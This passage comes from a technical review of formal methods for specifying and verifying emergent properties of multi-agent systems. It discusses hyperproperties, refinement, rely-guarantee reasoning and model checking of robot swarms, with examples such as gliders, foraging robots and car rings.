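*Properties of a Formal Method for Prediction of Emergent Behaviors*, an earlier paper by Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues, also reports that CSP cannot specify algorithms or data manipulation. None of the four methods could express how a spacecraft determines whether it has met its goals, or how it forms new ones. Rouff and colleagues thought WSCCS had the most potential for emergent behaviour and recommended combining it with the memory of X-machines.

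Rouff and colleagues' own WSCCS example falls far short of that potential. They gave each of a leader's actions a frequency, turned the frequencies into probabilities, and calculated that in the long run the leader spends a third of its time communicating, a third reasoning and a third processing data. For a group of leaders, they multiplied the weights of the individual actions, which treats each leader's choice as independent of the others'. They call both results emergent behaviour, although neither arises from interaction.

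The comparison is also weaker evidence against specifying emergent properties than the table suggests. Rouff and colleagues wanted a single method that would describe the spacecraft, track their goals and predict what the swarm would do. Stating what the swarm *should* do is a smaller task. For example, an engineer could require that the swarm eventually maps every asteroid a leader selects:

□(selected(*a*) → ◇mapped(*a*))

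This formula doesn't depend on which language describes the spacecraft. It is probably too strict for a swarm that loses most of its members, so the engineer would have to add a condition, such as enough imaging spacecraft surviving, or require only that the formula hold with some probability.

### Properties that no single run has

Some requirements are exact but don't correspond to any set of permitted traces. Suppose the owner of the resource controller promises that the average wait over all possible runs is at most two seconds. Every request takes one second in run *u* and three seconds in run *v*. A system that can produce both runs, with equal weight, averages two seconds and meets the requirement, but a system that can produce only *v* averages three and fails it. If the requirement were a set of permitted traces, *v* would have to belong to the set for the first system to pass, but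 then the second system would pass too.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) introduced a definition that covers such cases. They model a system as the set *T* of all its traces. An ordinary property, which they call a trace property, is a set *P* of permitted traces, and the system has it if every trace in *T* is also in *P* (*T* ⊆ *P*). A *hyperproperty* **H** is a set of sets of traces, and the system has it if *T* itself is one of those sets (*T* ∈ **H**). A hyperproperty therefore specifies which systems are acceptable, rather than which individual runs are. Every trace property *P* can be rewritten as a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of *P*. A limit on the average wait within each run is still a trace property.

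Secrecy is the main application. A policy called noninterference requires that the actions of users with access to secrets not affect what other users observe. Clarkson and Schneider express this as a condition on pairs of traces. For every trace of the system, there must be another in which nobody enters secret input but the other users see the same events, so whether a trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system has.

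Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, defined security properties in terms of sets of traces. A user who has observed some public events works out every trace that could have produced them. A security property is a condition on that set, for example that it always includes a trace without any secret events. Such properties fall outside the usual division into safety and liveness, as McLean also argued in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*.

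Zakinthinos and Lee show that an exact condition can still be the wrong one. A system that only copies public events into a secret journal reveals nothing about what users with access to secrets are doing, but it fails the condition just mentioned because every public event leaves a secret journal entry. The system passes McLean's weaker condition, which requires only a trace without secret *inputs*.

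*Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity* (2014) describes hyperproperties as emergent because a verifier has to examine several traces together, which can account for interactions between component systems. The comparison is useful, but hyperproperties and emergent properties are different. A single program that handles a secret can have or lack a hyperproperty without interacting with any other agent, while free flow on the ring is emergent and is an ordinary trace property. Properties that involve several traces can still be specified exactly, since newer temporal logics let a formula quantify over traces as well as moments. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys these logics, along with algorithms for checking, monitoring and synthesis.

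Hyperproperties weaken one advantage of axioms, which is that adding an axiom never invalidates a trace property. A new axiom removes traces, and this can invalidate a hyperproperty. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A more detailed version that always outputs the secret bit permits no new behaviour, but it reveals the secret.

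The same can happen to the resource controller. Its three original rules let it serve waiting agents in any order, so nobody can infer from the permitted orders which agents its owner considers important. If the designer adds the axiom "serve the more important agent first", the proof that two agents never receive the resource at the same time still holds, but anyone who watches the grants can work out the owner's ranking.

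### "Flocks well"

A designer may also be unable to write a formula because the requirement is vague. For example, "the birds flock well" is hard to specify because "well" has no precise meaning. Di Stefano (2020), in *Modelling and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems via Sequential Emulation*, observes that a group's orderly behaviour can appear to have little relation to the rules its members follow. That makes flocking hard to predict from the birds' rules, which is a different problem from specifying it.

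The designer could try to specify flocking by requiring that all the birds eventually fly in the same direction as one another and continue to do so. This excludes a flock that wheels round, because the birds at the front turn before those at the back. The designer might then require only that each bird's direction differs by at most 30 degrees from those of its nearest neighbours. Twelve birds spaced around a circle can meet this condition without sharing a direction, if each flies at 30 degrees to the next. Whether a circling group counts as a flock depends on the designer's purpose.

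Szabo and Teo avoided vagueness by choosing a definite criterion, at least five birds of a kind flying together. A designer of logical agents would have to choose one too before writing an axiom that the controller "treats its customers well". Vagueness therefore affects both kinds of system, and deciding what the words mean removes it.

### Good local goals and a bad result

Even if the global goal is exact, the designer usually has to give each agent its own goal. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when these local goals only approximate the global one in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*. They call it emergence when the agents satisfy their local specifications but the group violates the global one.

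The tests used two small grid worlds with two agents each. An agent lost 1 point for every step and gained 50 for every target it reached. Some agents planned their routes and others learned theirs by trial and error, in both cases without taking the other agent into account.

In the first world, the agents had to collect coins laid out along a quarter of a circle. One agent was equally far from the coins at the two ends. If it chose the end nearer to the other agent, it followed that agent along the whole arc and collected nothing, because that agent reached every coin first. In an example with five coins, this took 20 steps.

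In the second world, a single door joined two rooms, and each agent had to reach a target in the other's room. Either agent alone would have reached its target, but the two arrived at the door together and blocked each other until the run ended at the experimenters' limit of 30 steps.

Altmann and colleagues then changed the local goals. They gave planning agents different costs for different parts of the grid. In the coin world, learning agents counted a coin as further away if the other agent was in the way. At the door, one of the learning agents received an extra target that sent it on a short detour. The agents now shared the coins, and both got through the door, in an average of 13 steps for the learning agents and 16.8 for the planners. They also tried 20 random coin arrangements. The chasing had occurred in 15 of them, and the changes reduced the average number of steps by at least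 four.

These are toy worlds, as Altmann and colleagues acknowledge, and training for the second one succeeded in only six of ten attempts. The remedies also came from people who had seen what went wrong. But the experiments separate two tasks that are easy to confuse. The aim in the second world is simple to write:

◇atTarget(*a*) ∧ ◇atTarget(*b*)

The blocked door violates this formula, so the designer could easily specify the property. The difficulty was finding local goals that would bring it about. Replacing the agents' rewards with axioms would not help by itself, since "I eventually reach my target" also does not mention the other agent.

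### What nobody thought of

Winfield and colleagues' four-step method for developing a swarm includes writing down "any anticipated or desired emergent behaviours". A designer can clear up a vague aim by making a decision and can correct a poor local goal after a failure, but the real limit on specification is that nobody can write a formula, however carefully, for a property that has not occurred to them.

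The limit is narrower than it first appears. To exclude a failure, a designer has to think of the kind of outcome that matters, but doesn't have to foresee what would cause it. The formula for the two rooms rules out the blockage without referring to doors or to agents that arrive together. A rule that spacecraft never collide covers every cause of a collision.

Suppose the designer of the chasing agents had required only that they eventually collect all the coins. The run in which one agent trails uselessly behind the other satisfies this requirement, because the other agent collects everything. Altmann and colleagues also aimed for as few steps as possible, which exposed the waste. A designer who had not thought about wasted effort would have had a correct proof that the agents met the requirement, even though one of them did nothing useful.

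Rouff and colleagues define emergent behaviour partly by the fact that nobody foresaw it, and they hope formal methods can help. Tools already generate test cases from formal specifications. Rouff and colleagues suggest that similar techniques could propose emergent behaviours for engineers to consider, but they don't demonstrate this for ANTS. General-purpose requirements, such as the absence of deadlock, help in a more modest way, since engineers can apply them without having imagined a system's particular faults. Methods that look for emergence without a prior definition can flag unusual states, but a person still has to decide which of them matter.

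Agents built from axioms have the same limit, as in the earlier examples of the keeping rule and the immortal turkey. The exclusion rule is easier to verify as an axiom than as a requirement written alongside a conventional program, but it has the same gaps as a specification. For example, neither version forbids an agent from keeping the resource for an hour without using it, and someone would have to think of that case before adding a rule against it.

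## Deriving the behaviour of the whole from the parts

A formula that states exactly how a swarm or a factory should behave is of limited use until somebody shows that the agents' own rules produce that behaviour. A verifier can use every line of a single program's code, but for a large group an engineer would rather examine each agent once, record its behaviour in a short specification and reason from the specifications alone. This works only if the facts established about each agent separately remain true when the agents interact, and are enough to derive the behaviour of the group.

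### A chain of three agents

Fisher and colleagues verify a single agent by proving that its specification implies a property, and they extend the idea to groups. Suppose a designer replaces one agent, whose specification is SPEC, with three agents *A*, *B* and *C*. They call this a decomposition, and the designer has to prove

⊢ (SPEC(*A*) ∧ SPEC(*B*) ∧ SPEC(*C*) ∧ Υ) ⇒ SPEC

where Υ is a formula about the environment in which the agents run.

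In their simplest pattern, the agents pass a result along a chain. Suppose a workshop must eventually complete every order:

□(order → ◇done)

The three agents divide the work between them. To show what the environment contributes, the following version separates sending a message from receiving it:

- *A*: □(order → ◇send(*m*₁))
- *B*: □(receive(*m*₁) → ◇send(*m*₂))
- *C*: □(receive(*m*₂) → ◇done)
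- Environment: □(send(*m*) → ◇receive(*m*)), for each message *m*

The proof follows the messages:

1. If an order arrives, *A* sends *m*₁ at that moment or later.
2. The environment delivers every message, so *B* eventually receives *m*₁.
3. *B* then eventually sends *m*₂, and *C* eventually receives it.
4. *C* eventually completes the order.

Without the formula for the environment, SPEC cannot be proved from the three agents' specifications. In a run where an order arrives, *A* sends *m*₁, and nothing else ever happens, *A* has met its specification. *B* and *C* have met theirs too, because neither has received anything to act on. The order is never completed, so SPEC is false even though all three specifications are true. An engineer who examined only the three agents, however thoroughly, would find no fault in any of them.

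Fisher and colleagues treat the environment as an agent too, which they call a context. The context receives each broadcast and forwards it to the agents it contains. Message delivery therefore has its own specification, which an engineer can verify like any other.

The proof about cars on a ring also assumes that cars fill at most half the cells. This is a fact about the environment, so it has to come from a description of the road, not from any car's program. A property can therefore follow from all the agents' rules and the environment together even if it is not in any single agent's rule.

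Unlike the agents in the chain, those in Jennings's factory may refuse a request. An accurate specification for such a *B* would be □(receive(*m*₁) → ◇(send(*m*₂) ∨ refuse)). The same proof then shows that every order eventually leads to a finished product or a refusal, which is still an exact guarantee but a weaker one. To recover the original guarantee, the designer has to limit when *B* may refuse, which reduces its autonomy.

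These proofs use only the agents' specifications, so they apply whether an agent is written as axioms or in Java. Fisher and colleagues allow either. If an agent is written in code, somebody must also prove that the code meets the agent's specification. Other code that meets the same specification can then replace it without changing the proof about the group, as with Hoare's subroutines.

They also require the combined specifications to be satisfiable. Contradictory premises imply everything, so without this requirement any property could be proved of a team of agents whose specifications conflict. Interacting axioms within a single agent pose the same danger on a smaller scale.

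### Guarantees with conditions attached

In the chain, *A* does not depend on *B* or *C*. Agents often depend on each other in both directions, and each can then guarantee its behaviour only if the others behave. Cliff Jones developed rely-guarantee reasoning in the early 1980s for programs in this position that share memory. The engineer writes two conditions for each program:

- The *rely condition* limits what steps the other programs may take.
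- The *guarantee condition* limits the program's own steps, on the assumption that the others respect its rely condition.

The engineer verifies each program against its rely and guarantee conditions, then checks that each program's guarantee condition implies the rely condition of every other program.

The resource controller has a problem that the second check can catch. Every step of the controller preserves its invariant, that any agent with the resource is the current value of *holder*, but another program could break the invariant by sending its own grant. The controller's rely condition must therefore include "no other program grants this resource".

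A second copy of the controller guarantees that it sends a grant only when its own *holder* is "nobody". This guarantee does not imply that the copy sends no grants, so the check fails and the engineer learns of the danger before running anything. One repair is to give each copy a separate resource to manage.

### Two processes that copy each other

Reasoning of this kind can look circular, since each program's good behaviour depends on the other's. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport used a very small example to show when the circle is harmless. Process *C* repeatedly copies the variable *d* into *c*, and process *D* repeatedly copies *c* into *d*:

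```
process C: repeat forever: c := d
process D: repeat forever: d := c
```

Both variables start at 0. If *d* stays 0, then *c* stays 0, and if *c* stays 0, then *d* stays 0. Both variables do stay 0, but this does not follow from the two conditional statements alone, because they would also be true if both variables were always 1.

A sound argument needs the starting values, both 0, and a stronger guarantee about each process. The guarantee is that if *d* has been 0 up to now, *c* will still be 0 after the next step, and the same holds with the variables exchanged. If either variable ever changed from 0, there would be a first step at which this happened. But at that step the process responsible would have copied a value that had been 0 until then, so it would have written a 0. Both variables therefore stay 0.

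Now replace "stays 0" with "eventually becomes 1 and stays 1". If *d* does this and *C* keeps running, *C* copies the 1, so *c* does it too. The corresponding statement about *D* is also true. Yet both variables stay 0 for ever, as the previous argument proved. (Without "and stays 1", the statements could fail, because *D* might overwrite a 1 with a 0 before *C* had copied it.)

The difference is that some process has to be the first to violate a safety property, whereas a liveness property can fail without a first violation. Each process can wait forever for the other without violating its guarantee. Writing the guarantees as axioms would not help, since the run in which both variables stay 0 satisfies them.

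Deadlock has the same structure. Each of the two programs guarantees to release what it holds once it has both resources. Both guarantees are true even if each program takes one resource and waits forever for the other. To prove liveness, an engineer has to break the circle by finding something that happens unconditionally, and from it an order in which the programs can make progress. If both programs take resource 1 before resource 2, a program that holds resource 2 already has everything it needs. It finishes its work and releases both resources, and the other program can proceed.

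### Secure parts, insecure whole

Some properties that hold for each part may not hold for the whole, even when no part depends on assumptions about the others. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy noninterference, a secrecy policy, while the system formed by connecting them does not.

In his example, two systems receive secret messages and send them at unpredictable times and in unpredictable numbers. Each counts every secret message it sends or receives until a public stop signal arrives, then publicly reports whether the total was odd or even.

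Each of the two systems is secure by itself. If an observer sees the report "odd", the secret input could have been anything, because the system might have sent enough messages of its own to make the total odd. For every run with secret input, there is a run without secret input in which the public sees the same events.

The engineer now connects the systems so that each one's outgoing secret messages go to the other, while people outside can still send secret messages to either. System *A* also passes its stop signal to system *B*, so both stop counting together. Suppose the systems exchange three messages and somebody outside sends one more to *A*:

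| System | Messages exchanged | Secret messages from outside | Total | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 3 | 1 | 4 | even |
| *B* | 3 | 0 | 3 | odd |

If nobody outside sends a secret message, both systems count the same messages, so their reports always agree. An observer who sees the reports disagree therefore knows that somebody outside has sent a secret message.

Before the systems were connected, *A* could hide an incoming message by sending one of its own. Now every message *A* sends also changes *B*'s total. Connecting them removes some runs that were possible for each system alone, so a hyperproperty such as noninterference may no longer hold.

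McCullough proposed a stricter condition, *restrictiveness*, which still holds when systems that satisfy it are connected. Roughly, after a secret input the system must still be able to give the public the same view as before, even if a public input arrives immediately afterwards. *B* fails because, when a secret message arrives just before the stop signal, *B* cannot delay the signal and has no time to send a balancing message. An engineer who rejects *B* on these grounds avoids the leak without examining the connected pair.

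*Separability*, which McLean studied, also holds for a system built by connecting components that each have it. It requires that every possible course of secret events be compatible with every possible course of public ones. A builder can therefore check components for security one at a time, but will reject some harmless ones, such as one that keeps a secret journal of public events.

### Whether emergent properties refine

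The proofs so far begin with agents already designed. A designer who starts from the desired group behaviour must first find suitable agents. The classical method for this is refinement, which makes a specification more detailed step by step. To justify a step, the designer writes a *retrieve relation* between the detailed states and the abstract states they represent, then proves that the detailed operations have the effects the abstract specification requires.

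Polack and Stepney (2005) argued in *Emergent Properties Do Not Refine* that this method does not naturally extend to emergence. In their example, a designer wants to use a cellular automaton to meet a requirement for gliders, which are small repeated patterns. A glider must cross a region, and when two gliders meet, they must produce a single one that continues in the direction of one of them.

They see a gap between the language of the requirement, which describes motion, and the language used to describe the cells, which has no word for motion. In classical refinement, by contrast, the designer can express the detailed specification's concepts in the language of the abstract one.

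The operations do not match either. The requirement treats "move the glider" as a single operation, but no cell has a corresponding operation. In the Game of Life, the smallest box around a glider shifts one cell in one direction, stays put for a step, shifts one cell at right angles, and stays put again. Polack and Stepney think it is misguided even to look for a matching operation, because the movement is supposed to emerge rather than be programmed.

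A further difficulty is that neither the requirement nor the cells' rule determines which cells should be alive at the start. The designer has to "rig" the starting state by placing a known glider in it with enough empty space around the glider.

Refinement theory can handle detailed operations that have no abstract counterpart, which weakens the objection about operations. Boiten's *Introducing extra operations in refinement* compares several ways of doing this, including *stuttering steps*, which change the detailed state but not the abstract state. For a single glider on an empty grid, let "the glider is at position *p*" correspond to any of the four successive patterns that start from *p*. Three updates are then stuttering steps, and the fourth matches "move one cell diagonally". This retrieve relation links the glider's motion to the cells, even though no cell moves. A verifier can check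 the four updates by hand.

The Game of Life does not meet the requirement about collisions, because many collisions destroy both gliders. No retrieve relation could therefore make the proof succeed for every starting state. A designer could restrict how gliders may meet or choose another automaton, and in either case the failed proof would have been useful.

The Mondex electronic purses are also hard to reconcile with the paper's title. Polack and Stepney cite Mondex as a large industrial refinement that needed only one intermediate description. Yet in *Engineering Emergence*, written with Turner, they count its money transfers as weakly emergent, so by that definition engineers have already refined an emergent property.

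Polack and Stepney describe their work as a position paper. They expect some parts of an emergent system's development to allow classical refinement, and they admit that classical refinement also proceeds by trial and error. They think designers will eventually bridge the gap between languages with catalogues of patterns known to produce particular behaviours. Turner, Stepney and Polack proposed a more systematic method called rule migration, in which the designer works at the level of the emergent behaviour and then translates the design into an equivalent cellular automaton with only local rules. They demonstrate it with a simple random walk in two dimensions.

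Their argument is therefore most convincing as a claim about discovery. A designer can use refinement to confirm that particular local rules and a starting configuration produce gliders, but not to find those rules or that configuration.

### The case for conventional methods

Graeme Smith and Jeffrey Sanders are more optimistic. In *Formal Development of Self-organising Systems* (2009), they held that the usual top-down, incremental approach can cope with properties that emerge at the system level. In *Using conventional reasoning techniques for self-organising systems* (2012), they disputed the frequent claim that self-organising systems need new formalisms, supporting their view with two case studies they call simple but representative.

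Ralph-Johan Back's approach treats a distributed system as a single loop that starts in some state and then repeats its actions, possibly for ever. The cars on the ring fit this description, so the proof of free flow can use the ordinary tools for loops. It relies on facts that every pass preserves, such as the number of cars, and on the number of blocked cars never increasing.

*Formal development of multi-agent systems using MAZE* (Li and Smith, 2016) applies the approach in full to a harder example. MAZE extends Object-Z, a formal specification language. Its macro level describes what the whole system achieves, its meso level describes how the agents interact, and its micro level describes each agent's own behaviour.

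The example is a swarm of robots that assemble themselves into a given shape, based on an algorithm by Kasper Støy and Radhika Nagpal. The robots touch one another and can communicate only with their immediate neighbours. One robot, the seed, stores the target shape and takes up a position in it. To recruit others, it sets its number to 0 and sends 1 to its neighbours. They store that number and send 2 to theirs, and so on, until every robot has stored its distance from the seed. Unplaced robots then move towards robots with smaller numbers. When one reaches the seed, it receives a copy of the shape, takes a vacant position and begins to recruit in turn.

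Li and Smith derive this behaviour through five descriptions, each a refinement of the one before:

| Description | Level | What is new | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | macro | the target and the robots' positions | all robots take up the shape in one step |
| 2 | macro | which robots have a fixed place | fills one position after another |
| 3 | meso | which robots have recruited others | robots recruit others to neighbouring positions |
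| 4 | meso | distance numbers | robots follow the numbers one short move at a time |
| 5 | micro | each robot's memory and messages | robots act on what they remember and receive |

For each refinement, they write a retrieve relation and make four checks:

- Every starting state of the detailed system corresponds to a permitted starting state of the abstract one.
- Every detailed step either matches an abstract step or is a stuttering step.
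- The detailed system stops only in states where the abstract system would also stop.
- The detailed system cannot take stuttering steps for ever, unless the abstract system could too.

The last two checks prevent the liveness mistake in Abadi and Lamport's example, where every process behaves properly and nothing gets done.

### Faults that the checks found

Li and Smith's third description failed the check on stopping because, if no robot has a place at the start, no robot can recruit another, and the system stops with the shape unfilled. Li and Smith considered letting robots recruit before any had a place, but this did not fit the algorithm. They therefore required at least one robot to be in place from the start, which the seed provides.

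The fourth description failed the same check, because a robot could be ready to move but have nowhere to go. Støy had met this problem too and solved it by using porous shapes, like scaffolding. Li and Smith added the requirements that every position in the target have a vacant neighbour outside the target and that every robot have a vacant position beside it. The second requirement also rules out starting from a solid heap of robots, because those in the middle would have no vacant position beside them.

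In the fifth description, a robot asks a neighbour for directions and may learn of a robot with no vacant position beside it. The asker would then wait forever, so Li and Smith added an action that lets it abandon the move.

Messages caused another difficulty, because a distance number is useful only if its sender is still a neighbour when the number arrives. Li and Smith therefore made each robot wait to ask to move until its neighbours had received its earlier messages about distance. The builders of a real swarm would have to choose a waiting time long enough for those messages to arrive.

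None of these faults is visible in a single robot's rule. An engineer finds them by comparing the robots' collective behaviour with what the swarm is meant to achieve. Li and Smith's checks led them to each fault before anyone had built a robot.

### What the robot swarm does and does not settle

This case is less challenging than the gliders because the languages used to describe it are more similar. All five descriptions refer to positions, so Li and Smith don't have to explain motion in terms of things that do not move. Each placed robot also stores a copy of the target shape. The robots' rules leave out only the fact that the swarm eventually fills it.

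The proofs are also informal in places, and two steps do not seem to follow. In the fourth description, a robot may move only to a position next to two particular robots at once. The requirement about porous shapes ensures that each of those robots has a vacant neighbouring position, but not necessarily the same one. Li and Smith still conclude that a move is always possible until the shape is complete.

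The other problem is in the fifth description. A robot that has abandoned a move can immediately ask the same neighbour again, receive the same answer and abandon the move again. If no other robot acts, the rules as written allow this to continue for ever, which the fourth check should exclude. Li and Smith argue that the robots can send only a finite number of messages, but the details they give concern messages about distance, not repeated requests. Also assuming that every robot keeps getting a turn might help to repair the argument.

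Such gaps are common in long proofs by hand, and proof-checking software is good at exposing them. Li and Smith planned to translate MAZE into Event-B, a related formal method, to use its Rodin toolkit. The engineer would still have to supply the ideas. Each of the four refinements needed its own retrieve relation, and Li and Smith also had to find quantities, such as the number of target positions still to be filled, that limit the number of stuttering steps. The central idea, that robots can find their way by following numbers, came from Støy and Nagpal's algorithm, not from the refinement.

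This supports Polack and Stepney's point about discovery, but it does not separate emergent properties from others as sharply as their title suggests. The proof about a single resource controller also depended on somebody inventing a link between possession of the resource and the variable *holder*. Using agents made of axioms would not remove the need to invent such links. Every specification in the three-agent chain was a formula, but the designer still had to choose the intermediate messages and state that the environment delivers them.

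A successful proof of this kind is worth the effort when the group is large. Li and Smith's descriptions do not fix the number of robots, so once somebody fills the gaps, the same argument will apply to ten robots or ten thousand.

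## Checking emergent properties exhaustively

Li and Smith had to invent a retrieve relation for every step of their proof. Model checking requires less invention because a tool does the search once an engineer supplies a model of the agents and a formula. It is therefore the best evidence against the third premise, that nobody can verify a property that isn't written anywhere as thoroughly as one written out on its own.

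### Twenty arrangements of three cars

The ring of six cells with three identical cars has twenty states, one for each arrangement. To check the formula ◇□*free*, a model checker searches for a run that violates it, which is one where some car is blocked infinitely often. Because there are only twenty states, an endless run must eventually revisit a state, so the tool checks every loop for a blocked car.

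| Arrangement (and its rotations) | Number of states | Steps until free flow |
|---|---|---|
| 101010 | 2 | 0 |
| 110100 | 6 | 1 |
| 111000 | 6 | 2 |
| 110010 | 6 | 2 |

The only loop alternates between 101010 and 010101, and no car is blocked in either state. The formula is therefore true of every run on this ring, and the tool proves this without the earlier argument about empty cells.

So far the tool does no more than twenty simulations would, because each state has only one successor. That changes if the agents have choices. Suppose a driver with an empty cell ahead may hesitate for one step. The state 101010 then has eight possible successors, since each of the three drivers may go or stay. Free flow is no longer guaranteed, and a model checker would report a run such as this one:

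101010 → 100101 → 010011 → 101010

The driver in the first cell hesitates in the first step, and every driver who can move does so in the next two. If these three steps repeat for ever, some car is blocked in two of every three states. The engineer can see from this counterexample exactly how the property fails.

### The robot that never catches up

In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), Dixon, Winfield and colleagues used NuSMV, a general-purpose model checker, to check the radio rule that Winfield and colleagues had specified in temporal logic. Their robots move one cell per step on a square grid whose opposite edges join, and each robot can detect others in the eight cells around it. As before, a robot turns round when it loses contact. The formula □◇connected(*i*) must hold for each robot *i*, so no robot may stay out of contact for ever.

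Dixon and colleagues also had to decide when the robots act. They tried four possibilities, with two robots on grids from 5×5 to 8×8 and three robots on grids of 5×5 and 6×6:

| When the robots act | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| At any speed, provided each keeps getting turns | false | false |
| Once each per round, in any order | false | false |
| Once each per round, in a fixed order | false | false |
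| All at the same time | true | false |

The failures with two robots come from delayed reactions. In one, the robots lose contact, turn round at different times, and then travel south for ever, too far apart to detect each other. Dixon and colleagues considered such runs unrealistic because real robots move at nearly the same speed and check for contact several times per movement step, so both notice the loss at almost the same moment. Contrary to their initial expectation, they concluded that simultaneous action was the best model. Their reasons are good, but the favourable result for two robots depends on this choice of model.

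The failure with three robots is harder to dismiss. Two robots travel north while the third heads south. After one step the third loses contact, turns round and follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up. The other two do not turn back because each still has a neighbour.

Dixon and colleagues doubled the radio range, but the formula was still false for three robots. They also tried requiring each robot to have two neighbours. In the resulting counterexample, all three robots end up travelling in the same direction, but none has both of the others in range.

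Julien Nembrini, whose 2005 thesis describes the rule, had already discussed this weakness. It can occur whenever a single link connects a robot or a group to the rest of the swarm, and he intended his more elaborate beta algorithm to overcome it. NuSMV therefore found a known fault, but using only the robots' rule and a formula. Dixon and colleagues then ran a separate simulation with settings taken from the counterexamples and observed the same kind of failure.

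They also proved that a counterexample in which the robots act simultaneously extends to every larger grid, provided it does not depend on the joined edges. The favourable result has no such extension, so it covers only two robots on the grids they tried.

### State explosion

On an 8×8 grid, a robot can be in any of 64 cells, face four directions and be in one of two motion states, so it has 512 possible states. Two robots have 262,144 joint states and three have about 134 million. In the simultaneous version, NuSMV finished each check of two robots within two seconds, but many checks of three took more than an hour. Simulations of the rule typically use about 40 robots, which would have around 10¹⁰⁸ joint states. This growth in the number of states is called *state explosion*.

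One remedy is to count the agents in each state instead of tracking each agent. Twenty agents with five states each have 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, joint states. If the agents are identical and only the number in each state matters, there are only 10,626 possible combinations of counts. Adding another agent multiplies the number of joint states by five but raises the number of combinations only to 12,650.

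Counting loses the agents' identities. If one of two robots is searching for food at any moment while the other rests, the counts are the same whether the robots swap roles every hour or the same one searches forever. An engineer can use the counts to check that some robot is always searching, but not that every robot eventually rests.

The method also requires that the counts determine what can happen next. They do not for the ring of cars, because whether a car can move depends on where the others are. Including each car's position in its state would restore the missing information but also bring back much of the state explosion.

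### Hundreds of foraging robots

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher (2010) used counting to analyse foraging robots. Each robot is searching, grabbing food, carrying it to the nest, returning without any, or resting. It changes state with certain probabilities or when its time runs out. For example, a robot that finds nothing within 50 seconds goes home.

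The model keeps five counters instead of a description of each robot. At every step, equations determine how many robots move from one state to another, rounded to whole robots. PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, could then handle swarms of 100 to 500 robots. Konur and colleagues say that without counting they could not have handled even tens of robots.

The property to check was that the swarm would have at least its initial energy from 2,000 seconds until the run ended at 10,000 seconds. The check covered all these swarm sizes and chances of finding food from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. PRISM returned a probability of 0.59.

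The 0.59 seems to be the share of settings in which the swarm keeps its energy, not the chance that a particular swarm will do so. The equations replace the robots' random choices with averages, so in the model a swarm of a given size with a given chance of finding food always develops the same way.

The robots in this version also hardly interact. A robot's chance of finding food does not depend on how many others are looking, and Konur and colleagues left out collision avoidance. The swarm's energy is therefore little more than the sum of what separate robots gain and use, so checking it is a weak test of whether tools can verify emergent properties.

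Another version in the same paper is a better test because the property checked depends on how the robots affect one another. Resting robots become more likely to go out when many others bring back food, and less likely when many return without any. For swarms of 100 to 200 robots, PRISM gave a probability of 0.99 that at least ten robots would be searching at any time after 2,000 seconds.

### Blinkers and ducks

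A short proof can sometimes replace an exhaustive search. *Formal Verification of Emergent Properties* (Boumaza, Tolba and Ober, 2021) studies the blinker, a Game of Life pattern that starts as a row of three live cells. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. Each end cell has only one and dies, while the cells above and below the middle have three and come to life, forming a column. The column becomes a row again for the same reason, so the blinker alternates forever. This argument works on an unbounded grid, which a model checker could not search cell by cell.

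Boumaza and colleagues also specified the "traffic light", which consists of four blinkers around an empty square. The proof for one blinker applies here too because the blinkers do not affect each other. A cell that borders two blinkers has only two live neighbours, one from each, which is too few to bring it to life.

For a flock of ducks on a lake, they used the model checker UPPAAL. A central controller measures the distances between the ducks and informs each one whether it is close to the flock, far from it or in a collision. The three checks were:

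- On every run, the system never gets stuck.
- On every run, no duck ever collides with another.
- On at least one run, there is a moment when all the ducks are close together.

With 20 ducks, the check for getting stuck took almost two minutes and the collision check took 49 seconds. With 40 ducks, state explosion made both checks infeasible. The check for flocking took less than a tenth of a second even with 100 ducks.

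The last result, which Boumaza and colleagues regard as very good, shows only that a flock can form. To confirm this, UPPAAL can stop as soon as it finds one suitable run. The formula would be true even if the ducks scattered on every other run, or separated again a moment later. Showing that the ducks reliably flock would require a formula about all runs, such as "on every run, the ducks eventually come together and stay together". To confirm that formula, UPPAAL would have to cover the whole state space, as in the two checks that failed with 40 ducks.

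### From how many agents on

Verifying a property for one number of agents does not show that it holds for a larger number. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, give the example of a rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation but fails when another joins. They therefore look for an *emergence threshold*, a number of agents such that the property holds for every group of that size or larger.

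Crowding on the ring of cars has such a threshold. On a ring of 100 cells, which fits at most 100 cars, traffic never becomes permanently free-flowing with 51 or more.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio model a swarm of *n* robots as *n* copies of an agent template, all acting at the same time. The template specifies a robot's possible positions on a finite grid, its internal states, the actions it may take in each state, and how its state changes. The change can depend on the robot's own action, the environment and which actions robots within range perform, but not on how many robots perform each one.

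The formula mentions a fixed number of robots. For example, "any two robots will eventually be in contact for good" mentions two. Since all the robots are copies, checking this formula for robots 1 and 2 is enough.

The procedure then has four steps:

1. Build one finite model that represents swarms of every size. It follows the robots in the formula exactly. For all the others, it records only which states contain at least one robot.
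2. Unfold this model into a tree of possible runs, and cut off each branch once it has repeated a loop so often that the formula cannot detect further repetitions. The more deeply the formula nests its temporal operators, the more repetitions the tree must include.
3. Calculate how many robots would be enough to carry out each branch. Take the largest result and add the number of robots in the formula. Call the total *t*.
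4. Use an ordinary model checker to test the formula on a swarm of exactly *t* robots.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that if the formula is true for *t* robots, it is true for every larger swarm, and likewise if it is false. If it is true, *t* is an emergence threshold. If it is false, no threshold exists.

The proof works because adding robots never removes a possible behaviour. An extra robot can share another's position and copy its actions. The set of actions around them stays the same, so no other robot reacts differently. More robots may make new behaviours possible, but the finite tree contains a limited number, and a swarm of *t* robots can already produce them all.

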